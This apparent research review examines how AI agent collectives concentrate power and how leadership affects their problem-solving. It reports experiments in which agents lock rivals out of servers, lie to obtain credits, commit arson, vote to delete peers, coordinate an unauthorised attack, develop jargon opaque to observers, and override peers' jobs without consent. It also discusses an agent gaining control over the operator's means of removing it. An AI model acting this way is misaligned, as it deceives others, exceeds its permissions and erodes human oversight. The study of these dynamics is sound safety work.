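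Agents would also have selfish reasons to support the law. Each will become obsolete as better models appear, so it would not want to set a precedent that the strong may take what the weak own. Critics object that one theft barely affects that precedent, so an agent that can get away with stealing still gains. Barnett answers that ordinary enforcement deals with individual thieves, while mass expropriation would require many agents to agree to a rule that might later be used against them. Barnett also expects agents to get better at coordinating gradually, so that people would notice power concentrating before it became extreme.

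The most direct reply comes from *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which was partly inspired by an online discussion between Barnett and Wei Dai. It examines why bargaining sometimes fails even though fighting is wasteful. Suppose two agents contest 100 units of computing time, each would use up 10 units by fighting, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning. The leader can expect 50 units from fighting and its rival 30, so both prefer any division that gives the leader between 50 and 70.

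Agreement can fail in two ways. If the agents cannot measure each other's strength, each may estimate its own chance of winning at 65% and demand at least 55 of the 100 units, so no division satisfies both. Agreement can also fail when power is shifting. If the leader's chance of winning will soon rise to 90%, it will then accept no less than 80 units, leaving the rival at most 20. The rival does better to fight now, when it can expect 30, unless the leader can make a binding commitment not to use its future strength.

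The essay is about war between AI and people, and some of these problems may be easier to solve between AI agents. Copies of one model can estimate each other's abilities better than strangers can, and a program that neither agent can change could enforce a promise. But promises are hardest to believe while power is shifting, and runaway concentration is a continuing shift in power. If the rival fights early as a result, it might weaken the leader or be eliminated.

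Barnett's argument also relies on institutions that most AI collectives lack. Agents inside one company's system usually own nothing and cannot sue each other, so they have no property rights to defend. Where such institutions exist, they make violent seizure less attractive but do not necessarily prevent concentration. Barnett accepts that AI systems might lawfully become vastly richer than people. An agent could likewise dominate a collective through trades that every other agent accepted, then use its wealth to influence the rules.

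### The premises that matter most

All five premises must hold for a small lead to end in autocratic rule. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%.

One of the two conditions that most need scrutiny is that the growth exponent stays above 1 as the lead grows. The evidence for this is mixed, and an operator can often lower the exponent by changing how it assigns tasks or budgets. The argument does not need this condition when designers appoint a dominant orchestrator, because the orchestrator then leads from the start.

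The other condition is that the leader gains control over the means of removing it, such as access rights, the channels other agents use to communicate, and the operator's ability to intervene. Both an appointed orchestrator and an agent that rose from equality need this control to become an autocrat. It lets a leader keep the others from joining forces and block changes to the growth rule. Even an agent with 91% of the influence would otherwise hold its position only as long as the operator or the other agents allow.

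## What experiments show about leaders and takeovers among agents

Agents in experiments have locked one another out of a server, set fire to simulated buildings and voted to delete their peers. These episodes are evidence of autocratic rule only if an agent or group gained control over the others, kept it, and left them no way to undo it. In the main experiments so far, agents have gained some form of control fairly often, but there is little evidence that they kept it.

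### Lockouts on a shared server

Anthropic's server dispute is the most direct test of a takeover by force. None of the three agents in each run knew at first that the others existed, and only one of them could complete its translation. Anthropic let the runs last four hours, carried out 120 for each model and sorted the endings into four kinds:

| Ending | What happened | Did one agent gain control? | Could the others undo it? |
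|---|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent removed the others' access | Yes | Not from their own accounts |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part | Yes | Probably, since nobody had to lock them out |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to stop | Depends on the agreement | Probably |
| Not settled | The conflict had no resolution | No | – |

Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed the programs they had used against each other and asked for a person to step in.

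The 98% counts how runs ended, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5 agents rarely took over. In some of the runs that ended in a truce, one agent had already locked out the others. Anthropic says its Mythos models often did this before making peace, and warns that more capable models can use force more quickly.

These reversals presumably depended on the winner letting the others back in. Anthropic attributes the truces to agents recognising that their rivals had conflicting orders and were not hostile. This behaviour is encouraging, but it is a weak safeguard because the locked-out agents had no protection if the winner chose to keep control.

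The runs that ended by force come closest to autocratic rule, though only over one server and for less than four hours. The winners were trying to finish a translation, and Anthropic's account doesn't indicate that they used their control for anything else. The experiment also provides little evidence about runaway concentration, because all three agents had administrator rights from the start and any of them could win in one move without first building up a lead.

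Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use, so the conflict is less artificial than it looks. But the agents had no common superior to settle it, and an operator could have prevented most of the lockouts by giving each agent fewer permissions.

### Winning by agreement

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents invented speed contests that let one agent win control with its rivals' agreement. In its private reasoning, the Rust agent called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled".

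The losers probably still had the access they needed to resume the fight, so the winner dominated with their consent. But that consent was poorly informed, because they did not know that the winner had looked for a test it expected to win. A contest over which translation was easiest to maintain might have ended differently. The users who had asked for the other two translations had not agreed to a contest.

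An outside observer would struggle to classify such a case from the outcome alone. All three agents accepted the result, and the same rule applied to everyone, but the agent that chose the rule benefited from it. Its advantage would have been more serious if the losers had also let it choose the rules of every later contest.

### Five simulated towns

Four hours is too short to show whether a leader can last. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Each of the first four towns ran all its agents on a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. All five towns had the same jobs, rules and starting resources.

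An agent died if its energy ran out, and recharging required credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more in regular contests that the other agents judged by vote. Agents could also give credits away or steal them. An agent's survival could therefore depend partly on the other agents' goodwill.

Any agent could propose a law, a new tool, or the creation or removal of an agent. A proposal passed if 70% of all agents supported it, and the proposer's support counted automatically. In a full town, a proposer needed six other supporters, and any four opponents could block a proposal.

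Akkil and Kokku work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation. As Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, explains, the company helps small businesses build AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in how people see agents. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own report, gives most of these results:

| Town | Survivors | Share of votes in favour | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
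|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 55–85% | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | Near 55% | 352 | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 55–85% | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | No votes | 2 | 0 |

These figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues repeated each run several times and found the same general pattern, though the exact numbers varied. The crime counts are also unreliable. The paper lists 237 violations in the mixed town, while the company's report lists 352. The paper also attributes 28 arson attacks to one agent in one section and 56 to the same agent in another.

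The prompts partly encouraged conflict. They described "social dominance" as one way to gain influence, though they also defined physical violence as criminal. The agent in charge of resources was supposed to build loyalty or destabilise rivals, and the "conflict mediator" was supposed to create conflict. But the agents in the Claude town had the same prompts and committed no recorded crimes, so the prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

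Agents in the Grok town began punching each other within hours, and five of them had broken the rules by the end of the first day. They kept retaliating until the town died out, but the violence did not produce a ruler. Nobody took charge in the GPT-5-mini town either, and its agents died because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

### A town that voted almost unanimously

Over 15 days, the Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. On the first day, they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable.

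Emergence AI describes this as a "rubber-stamp dynamic", in which agents participate often but rarely dissent. Akkil and colleagues describe the town the same way, though they also see the large number of votes as a sign of active engagement. Both descriptions could be true, since agents can read proposals carefully and still approve nearly all of them.

The voting rule may also have hidden some dissent. A proposal passed automatically once it had seven supporters, so up to three of the ten agents may not have had time to object. The average of 5.7 recorded votes per proposal is consistent with this, because the proposer needed only six other supporters. The 98% agreement rate therefore covers only the agents that voted, and agreement among all ten could have been lower.

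Near-unanimous voting does not mean that one agent decided for the rest. Flora proposed the tax, Anchor the testing rule and Anvil a system of reputation scores. Neither account describes an agent that could impose its wishes on the others. All ten agents were copies of one model, so they may also have liked the same proposals independently. The prompt had told them to weigh the pros and cons and not to approve everything, so they were not simply following an instruction to agree.

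So much agreement could still make a takeover easier. If an agent had proposed giving itself a permanent veto, the others might have approved that as readily as they approved the tax. Researchers could test this by having one agent propose such a veto and, if it passes, asking the others to repeal it. If a town rejected the veto, that would suggest its agents don't approve proposals automatically, even if they approve most of them.

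The Claude agents also lied to one another despite their agreement. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against the records and confirmed 18 in which agents asked for credits by falsely claiming to have none. No other town had as many, but the messages came from only a handful of episodes because agents often sent the same claim to several others. The false claims took resources from other agents without giving anyone authority over them, much as the agreement in Anthropic's pricing game harmed buyers without putting anyone in charge.

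### Two agents against the rest

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues recorded. Verdict reports that the town saw "factional conflict" and that one agent voted to remove itself and its partner. Emergence AI identifies that agent as Mira and calls the episode the Mira–Flora case, so the partner was presumably Flora.

Flora and Mira come closest to being a faction in these towns, but only if they coordinated their attacks. Their partnership makes coordination more likely, though the messages between them would be better evidence than the number of crimes.

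Their attacks did give them some control over the others. A fire closed a building for four hours, and agents could do research or file complaints only in certain buildings. Kade, an agent running on Claude, had broken no rules in the Claude town, but it threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora burned down Kade's home and set fire to the library twice. This did not stop Flora. Two days later, it set more fires than it had early in the run.

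The pair had less success with the town's laws. A proposal needed the support of 70% of agents, but only a little over half of all votes were in favour. Flora once announced that a new article of the constitution was in force when the town had rejected it. The other agents could look up the result, so the false announcement could give Flora lasting power only if they chose not to check.

The violations levelled off in the second half of the run. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but according to Emergence AI's report, the change coincided with the deaths of seven of the ten agents. With fewer attackers and fewer targets, there would be fewer crimes even if no agent had become more peaceful.

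Agents in some towns often offered to trade votes, but they rarely completed a trade. Akkil and colleagues counted about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes in the Grok town alone. Across all five towns, they could confirm only two completed trades, a swap of votes and a payment that the recipient returned. Every bribe failed because either the payment never arrived, the agent voted the other way, or someone gave the money back.

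### Wealth and vetoes among the survivors

By the end, wealth in the mixed town was more concentrated than it first appears. The Gini coefficient for the three survivors' credits was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for the ten agents in the Claude town. By the usual formula, three agents cannot have a Gini above 0.67, so 0.59 is close to the maximum. If their shares of the credits are *x* ≤ *y* ≤ *z*, then:

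*G* = ⅔(*y* + 2*z* − 1)

A *G* of 0.59 is possible only if *z* is between about 0.89 and 0.92, so one survivor must have held around nine tenths of the credits that all three needed to recharge.

That agent could in principle have decided whether the other two lived, but the wealth figure does not show that it dominated them. It may have been supporting them, since the agents in this town gave each other more credits than those in any other surviving town, an average of 4.44 per agent per day. The wealth figure also describes only the end of the run, so it does not show how long any agent had been rich.

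With only three survivors, the 70 percent voting rule also required unanimity if it counted only living agents, since two of three votes is about 67 percent. Each survivor could then veto its own removal. In a town of four, three votes would have been enough, so the others could have removed any one agent. A rule meant to require broad support can therefore protect a dominant agent once enough of the others are gone.

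The agents approved a proposal to create another member, called Lux, and spent several days preparing to welcome it. The town hall recorded the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. An administrator, a separate AI agent that the residents could not see, was responsible for carrying out decisions. Akkil and colleagues designed it to act only on proposals, but to change their town, the residents still depended on its ability to carry out their votes.

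### Removal by vote

According to Emergence AI, Mira, one of the two most destructive agents, cast the decisive vote for its own removal. In its diary, it described this as the only act left to it that "preserves coherence". Its dominance was therefore temporary and ended through the regular procedure.

The episode is weaker evidence that the other agents could have removed Mira against its will. If Mira's vote was decisive, the proposal would have failed without it. A violent agent that wanted to stay could have voted no, and the town's high threshold might then have prevented its removal.

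The power to remove an agent can also help an aspiring autocrat. In a second study, released in September 2026, Emergence AI exposed agents to phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley reports that in one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. An agent that could reliably supply such information might eliminate its rivals one by one while casting only one vote against each. Barkley does not describe any agent doing this, and the vote is better evidence that most of the agents were careless than that one was secretly leading them.

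Deletion is also harder to undo than a lockout, since a locked account can be reopened after the facts come out. A deleted agent can't argue its case, and if the remaining agents regret their vote, it can't help them oppose whoever misled them.

The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»* gives more detail from the September study, which covered eight towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each used models from a single developer, the eighth used a mix, and most ran for 16 days. The agents gradually developed their own jargon. Other language models judged that a technically trained observer could not understand 40% of messages in the Gemini town, 35% in the OpenAI town and 30% in the Claude town.

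Jargon makes the three conditions for autocracy harder to check, although, as the study notes, it is not by itself evidence that agents were hiding anything. An observer who cannot follow a third of the messages may see that a vote was unanimous but miss an order or threat that came before it.

### Leaders that nobody appointed

An agent can claim to lead without gaining any control. The magazine Shaastra describes a case from AI Village, a project in which 15 agents were testing a video game they had built together. When the agent GPT struggled to advance, another agent, DeepSeek, appointed itself taskmaster and demanded a progress report every 30 seconds. These demands would count as even temporary dominance only if they changed what the other agents did.

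Better evidence of influence comes from the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that several agents became coordinators, though nobody had appointed them. One sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those sent while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

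Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In many cases, this coordinator had appointed a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take the risk, sometimes with considerable pressure. The coordinator gained real influence over what other agents did by organising work that many of them already wanted done.

No single agent came close to deciding for all the others. About nine tenths of the assignments came from agents other than the coordinator, though some of these agents were passing on the coordinator's work. The agents also developed signals for stopping or vetoing one another's actions, which helped them manage shared systems but did not prevent every conflict.

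All the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack had stopped running by the morning of 12 July. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had produced little of use. The coordinators' influence ended with their runs, without other agents having to overthrow them, so the incident doesn't show whether the group could have removed a coordinator that kept running and refused to step aside.

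### Rules that outlast their authors

An agent may keep its influence after its run is ended, because its rules may stay in force. *TERRALINGUA* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, used a simulated world in which agents gather energy, talk, reproduce and die. The texts they write remain after their deaths, and one agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote, "The grid forgets; artifacts remember." Later agents can read, change or build on these texts.

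The agents developed norms of cooperation, divided up work and made some attempts at governance. The researchers traced differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation. Governance could therefore affect how a population developed, even though no agent lived long enough to rule indefinitely.

Agents can ignore another agent's attempt to govern them, so the attempt alone does not amount to control. A dead agent still has influence if later agents follow its rules, but those agents can rewrite any rule that no longer suits them. The arrangement would become autocratic if one living agent or faction had sole power to edit or enforce the rules and used it to stop the others from changing them. That control could last for generations, even if different agents came to hold it.

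To find such patterns, the researchers had language models analyse the agents' records without intervening in the simulation. Language models can analyse far more behaviour than people could read, but their labels need checking. In the mixed town of *Emergence World*, a language model flagged 28 messages as deceptive. Akkil and colleagues checked these against the records and confirmed 12, rejected seven and could not settle nine. Some of the rejected flags were on truthful reports of thefts or fires. A language model looking for leaders could similarly miscount agents as leaders when they give orders that nobody obeys.

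## How central authority affects problem-solving and the generation of ideas

Central authority can help with one part of a collective's work and harm another. Most projects involve producing ideas, judging them and carrying out the best ones. An orchestrator may reduce the variety of ideas if it announces its favourite at the start, or increase it by asking each agent to explore a different approach. A single well-informed agent may judge ideas better than a committee. To carry out a plan, agents must avoid undoing each other's work, and a leader can help them do so even if it has no ideas of its own.

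A single score for the finished product combines these effects. A collective that thinks of many good ideas but picks a bad one gets the same score as a collective that thought only of the bad one.

### Measuring how much ideas differ

Idea diversity is how much a collective's proposals differ from one another, regardless of quality. Researchers usually measure it with text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers (3,072 in the OpenAI model that Lai and colleagues used), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 if their vectors point the same way and about 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

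Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used three measures built on these similarities:

| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise distance | 1 minus the similarity of two proposals, averaged over all pairs | How far apart the proposals are |
| Disorder | 1 − *φ*, where *φ* is the proposals' average similarity to the centre of the group | How loosely they gather around one theme |
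| Vendi score | exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*) | How many entirely different proposals the set is equivalent to |

The *λᵢ* in the Vendi score are the eigenvalues of the table of all similarities, divided by the number of proposals. For two proposals with similarity *s*, they are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated proposals score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. Fifty proposals with a pairwise similarity of 0.7 score only about 5.8.

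The first two measures are almost the same. When every embedding has the same length, as OpenAI's do, the pairwise distance is very nearly 1 − *φ*², so their agreement adds little evidence. The Vendi score has better support. When five doctoral students compared sets of proposals without knowing where they came from, the score matched their majority view of which set was more diverse 87% of the time.

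None of these measures reflects the quality of an idea, so a collective that strung random words together would score very well. Creativity researchers therefore require an idea to be both new and useful. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five people rate each idea's novelty and usefulness from 0 to 1, then multiplied the two ratings. An idea rated 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness scores 0.09, while one rated 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30.

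Novelty also differs from diversity, because a hundred copies of one novel idea are not diverse. Hu and colleagues found that ways of organising a discussion that made ideas more novel tended to make them less useful. Giving GPT-4.1 agents personas made their ideas less novel and more useful, and hardly changed their creativity score.

### Groups with and without a leader

Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of group, all running on the model DeepSeek-V3. Each group discussed a topic in AI research and wrote a proposal, and the researchers ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. DeepSeek-V3 then graded a sample of 60 proposals from each kind of group on a scale from 1 to 10:

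| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Mixed ranks | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No assigned ranks | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

These scores only partly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that authority suppresses diversity. The students without a leader produced the most varied proposals, but the group with a leader came second, ahead of the group without any ranks. The experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals.

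The students differed from the other groups both in lacking a leader and in having prompts that told them they were beginners. In a follow-up where all the agents were peers, senior researchers produced slightly more varied proposals than juniors. In another, where every agent saw the whole conversation, the senior researchers scored 3.13 and the students 2.24. (These scores are lower than those in the table because they compare proposals on the same topic.) The students' advantage therefore depended on how the discussion was set up. A fair test of leadership would give the same agents the same prompts with and without a leader.

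The transcripts give clearer evidence of what a leader does. Collaborators opened their turns with phrases of agreement, such as "Building on", in about 61% of the discussions with a leader, and with phrases of disagreement in fewer than 1%. Their contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 between later speakers' contributions and the first speaker's in the student groups. In one discussion of reinforcement learning, the leader assigned one collaborator to exploration and the other to scaling up. Neither proposed anything else, and the final proposal combined the two assignments.

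A leader can apparently narrow the range of ideas within each discussion without narrowing it across all discussions. Fifty discussions can still produce varied proposals if each has its own leader and those leaders start from different points, but a collective that holds only one discussion would get only one leader's agenda.

The grades also show why diversity needs a separate measure, since the students' proposals were the most diverse as a set but individually got the lowest marks for novelty. Multiplying average novelty by average workability gives a rough version of Hu's creativity score. On this score, the students tie with the least diverse group at 51.5 out of 100, and the group with a leader comes last at 45.5. These figures call for some caution because DeepSeek-V3 was grading its own proposals.

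### Pairs that chose their own partners

Lai and colleagues tested the ten agents from their "cocktail party" on a small creative task. Each answer had to be a coherent sentence of at most 40 words that used seven unrelated words. A single agent answered repeatedly, so that it gave as many answers as the collective. The other answers came from pairs that had formed freely or from pairs the researchers had formed by matching the most distant agents. Variance here measures how widely the sentences' embeddings scatter around their average:

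| Who wrote the sentences | Variance of embeddings | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.078 | 82.3% |
| Pairs that formed freely | 0.091 | 94.7% |
| Pairs of distant agents | 0.110 | 93.2% |

Chance could easily explain the difference in variance between one agent and the free pairs (*p* = 0.254), but much less easily the difference between one agent and the distant pairs (*p* = 0.001). Both kinds of pair produced more valid answers than one agent, which Lai and colleagues attribute partly to partners checking each other's work.

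This is modest evidence for dispersed structures. The experiment used only five sets of words, and it compared pairs with a single agent, so it doesn't show whether a pair with a leader would have done worse. The most varied sentences came from pairs whose members had not chosen each other. An orchestrator could match distant agents in the same way and leave the writing to them, which would give it power over who works together but not over what they propose.

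A later experiment supports the same conclusion. According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic reported in April 2026 on teams of research agents, some of which had a different starting direction for each agent and some of which had no directions. Anthropic sorted the agents' methods into 11 families and tracked their Shannon entropy, which is high when work is spread evenly over many families and zero when every agent uses the same one. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected teams, which also performed far worse. Whoever assigns the starting directions has some central authority, but that authority can end once the agents begin work.

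### Agents that think alike without a ruler

Removing a leader does not remove the similarities that agents start out with. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often act alike where different people would not. Copies of a model differ only in the software around them and in what they have read so far. When these are also similar, the agents tend to make the same choice, even among an enormous number of options.

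Of 30 agents, 18 named their working copies "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where agents could write about anything, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a group of agents to each create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

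Such similarity can cause practical problems as well as dull stories. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited bandwidth all began checking it up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests.

Copying can reduce variety further. A 2026 study by Zomer and De Domenico in *npj Artificial Intelligence* compared swarms of language-model agents with simple simulated particles. AgentWiki's *collective agent behavior* seems to summarise the same study, though it lists different authors. The agents searched for the highest value of a mathematical function. Each proposed a solution, saw its neighbours' results and reconsidered its strategy. Individual agents made better decisions than particles, but as a swarm they agreed too early on solutions that were not the best. This is called premature convergence, and it can happen without a leader when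 the same conformity that lets agents agree on a name makes them stop searching.

Adding agents helps only a little. When Chen and colleagues increased their groups from three agents to seven, the average Vendi score within a topic, a measure of diversity, rose 7%, from 3.09 to 3.32. Hu and colleagues found no gain in creativity when teams grew from three agents to six.

Changing how agents work together may add more variety than changing their number. In its search for security flaws, Anthropic also ran agents that worked separately. They found 21 flaws, including nine that the coordinated group missed even though it found 266. Part of the difference comes from where the agents looked, because Anthropic assigned the separate agents to particular sections of code.

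### The diversity theorem

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a well-known argument that variety can matter more than ability. In their model, every possible solution to a problem has a value. An agent starts from one solution and improves it as far as it can. In a group, another agent continues from there, and the group finishes when no member can improve the solution.

Suppose there are four designs, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Agent P can turn the designs worth 1 and 2 into the one worth 3, but can't improve on that. Agent Q can improve only the design worth 3, which it turns into the one worth 4. If the starting design is random, P ends with an average of 3.25 and Q with 2.75, so P is the better agent. Ten copies of P still average 3.25, while P and Q together always reach 4.

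The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one kind of agent can improve it.
- One kind of agent is better on average than every other kind.

Hong and Page proved that when a large enough pool of agents is drawn at random from a limited number of kinds, a large enough random group from that pool will almost certainly outperform an equally large group of its best members. In a very large pool, the best members are all copies of the single best kind, so they all get stuck in the same places. At each of those places, a large random group almost certainly has a member that can continue.

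The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's result follows almost entirely from its assumptions. The second assumption guarantees that a group with every kind of agent never gets stuck. The group of "ablest" agents consists of clones, so the theorem doesn't show that random agents would beat a team of different experts. In the example, an operator that refused to hire duplicates would choose both P and Q.

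A team of clones is an odd way to represent human experts, but it describes many AI collectives fairly well, because operators often run many copies of the best model they can afford. The theorem is therefore a useful warning about how to select agents, but it is not by itself an argument for flat groups. A group whose leader let Q continue from P's design would still benefit from variety, while a flat group made up only of copies of P would have no variety to benefit from.

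The theorem also assumes that agents never make a solution worse and always recognise a better one. Language models do not reliably meet either condition, and a collective benefits from a good idea only if someone who has the power to choose it can recognise it. In Anthropic's test of hidden facts, most groups chose the worse option even though their members together knew enough to reject it.

### Who should judge

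In an early experiment, having one leader choose the answer worked better than a vote. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a collective that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. Three vision models could see the picture. A language model called the organiser asked them questions for a fixed number of rounds, reading their answers before asking the next one. It then summarised the conversation for a second language model, the leader, which chose the final answer.

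The researchers called this arrangement "monarchical". It answered 67.42% of the test questions correctly, compared with 60.3% for the best single model. A "democratic" version, in which the agents could see one another's answers and vote on them, did worse than the monarchy. Zhuge and colleagues suggested that giving the vision models a say led to worse decisions because those models understood language poorly. They thought stronger models might change the result.

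If this explanation is right, the leader's advantage came from being a better judge than the voters, so a weak leader would have had no such advantage. The leader never saw the picture and relied on the vision models for information about it. Accuracy rose gradually as the researchers increased the number of vision models from one to three. The best arrangement in this experiment collected information from several agents and let the one with the strongest language skills decide.

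*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) reports that flat teams consistently did better than hierarchical ones on reasoning tasks, the opposite of Zhuge's result. This was especially true of tasks with several steps, where open communication helped the agents coordinate. More diverse teams were often less accurate, though they reflected more on how they were working. The two results may differ because a leader adds little when the other agents can judge the answer equally well.

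Giving every agent an equal say hurts a team's performance when one agent clearly knows more. Infobae describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams failed to match their most capable member, even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and the problem grew with team size. Letting the expert decide would avoid this, but an operator has to know which agent is the expert. A leader appointed for another reason could impose its mistakes just as easily.

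Agents may also need to see a whole plan to judge it. In a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS, a bank asked for ways to earn more from new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. A team with separate roles designed a campaign aimed at low-income areas. The team scored 0.8 for business results and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 and 1.0. Agents with narrow tasks concentrated on them, and some ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns or left those colleagues out of later conversations. An orchestrator that divides work into such narrow tasks needs to judge the whole plan itself, because its subordinates may not do so.

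Some problems may not need a collective. *The Cost of Coordination* compared single ChatGPT-4o agents with pairs on situation puzzles, in which the solver must work out the story behind a strange event, and concluded that the pairs explored more but discovered less. How a group discusses ideas may also matter less for stronger models. In Hu and colleagues' study, creativity scores for GPT-4.1 teams ranged from 0.212 to 0.308 depending on how they discussed their ideas. Scores for teams running on o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, ranged only from 0.322 to 0.345 at its high reasoning setting.

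### Carrying out shared work

A leader is most clearly useful when agents have to divide something that cannot satisfy everyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated users their own agents and had those agents share a resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The team's agents could send each other messages. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Claude Opus 5 and the second for Claude Sonnet 5:

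| Shared resource | Team's score | Coordinator's score | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | A leader |
| Queue for merging code | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | Clear priorities, with or without a leader |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% | Clearer instructions |
| Group orders and bookings | About half the coordinator's | – | Reading all messages before ordering |

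The score for the budget and the queue is the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The score for the clinic is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs altogether. The score for group orders is how often the final order met one user's specific request.

In the budget test, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted their agent to run a set of jobs overnight, but the budget was too small to run all the jobs. No agent had the task of deciding which jobs mattered most. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

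Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader that had no jobs of its own. In some runs only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Both kinds of leader improved the results for every size of team. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving 4 or 8 users did better than the coordinator. The success of the advisory leaders shows that a team can get much of the benefit of leadership without letting one agent control the shared resource.

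The other tests suggest that a leader helps by providing something specific, which a rule can sometimes provide instead. In the merge queue test, four agents each wanted to add a correction to a shared program before a deadline. With a leader and a clear order of priorities, the team reached 97% of the best result. Without the leader, Opus 5 agents did about as well once they knew the order, and Sonnet 5 agents did too when they were also told to drop the least important correction.

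In the clinic, a set of instructions raised the success rate of a leaderless Opus 5 team from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. The instructions were to book urgent patients for the same day, use relevant information even if it came from another caller, and complete the booking before ending the call.

A leader hardly helped with group orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed, allowing only a leader to complete the purchase. Opus 5 teams then respected the user's request in 47.4% of cases, compared with 45.5% when the researchers reran the orders without changes. Blocking the purchase until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. The problem was that agents ordered too soon, which a leader could also do.

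The effect of coordination also depends on the kind of task. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. Paliskara and colleagues, citing an earlier version of this work, report that coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Such tasks leave agents less to do in parallel, so they gain less from keeping one another informed.

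### A chief executive that made little difference

Appointing a leader doesn't guarantee that it will lead. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. Some groups were only told to form teams and work together, some were given a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers, and some had a chief executive. These differences had little effect. All three setups produced bad games, with confusing controls and action that ran too fast or too slowly for human players.

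The result doesn't prove leadership is useless. Anthropic says its models have poor taste in games, and a leader with poor taste cannot correct the poor taste of others. A small improvement in organisation may also be hard to see when every game is bad.

The choice of model mattered much more. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared program on Sonnet 4.6 and 980 on Opus 4.6, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Groups on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, but mainly because the agents kept to their own files and hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 combined shared work with a high rate of completed changes. An operator who saw only the number of completed changes could mistake agents that avoid each other for agents that cooperate well.

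### When taking over improves the score

An agent can sometimes improve the collective's result by overriding its peers. In the budget test, Paliskara and colleagues found that runs in which agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without such interference. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models interfered between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never.

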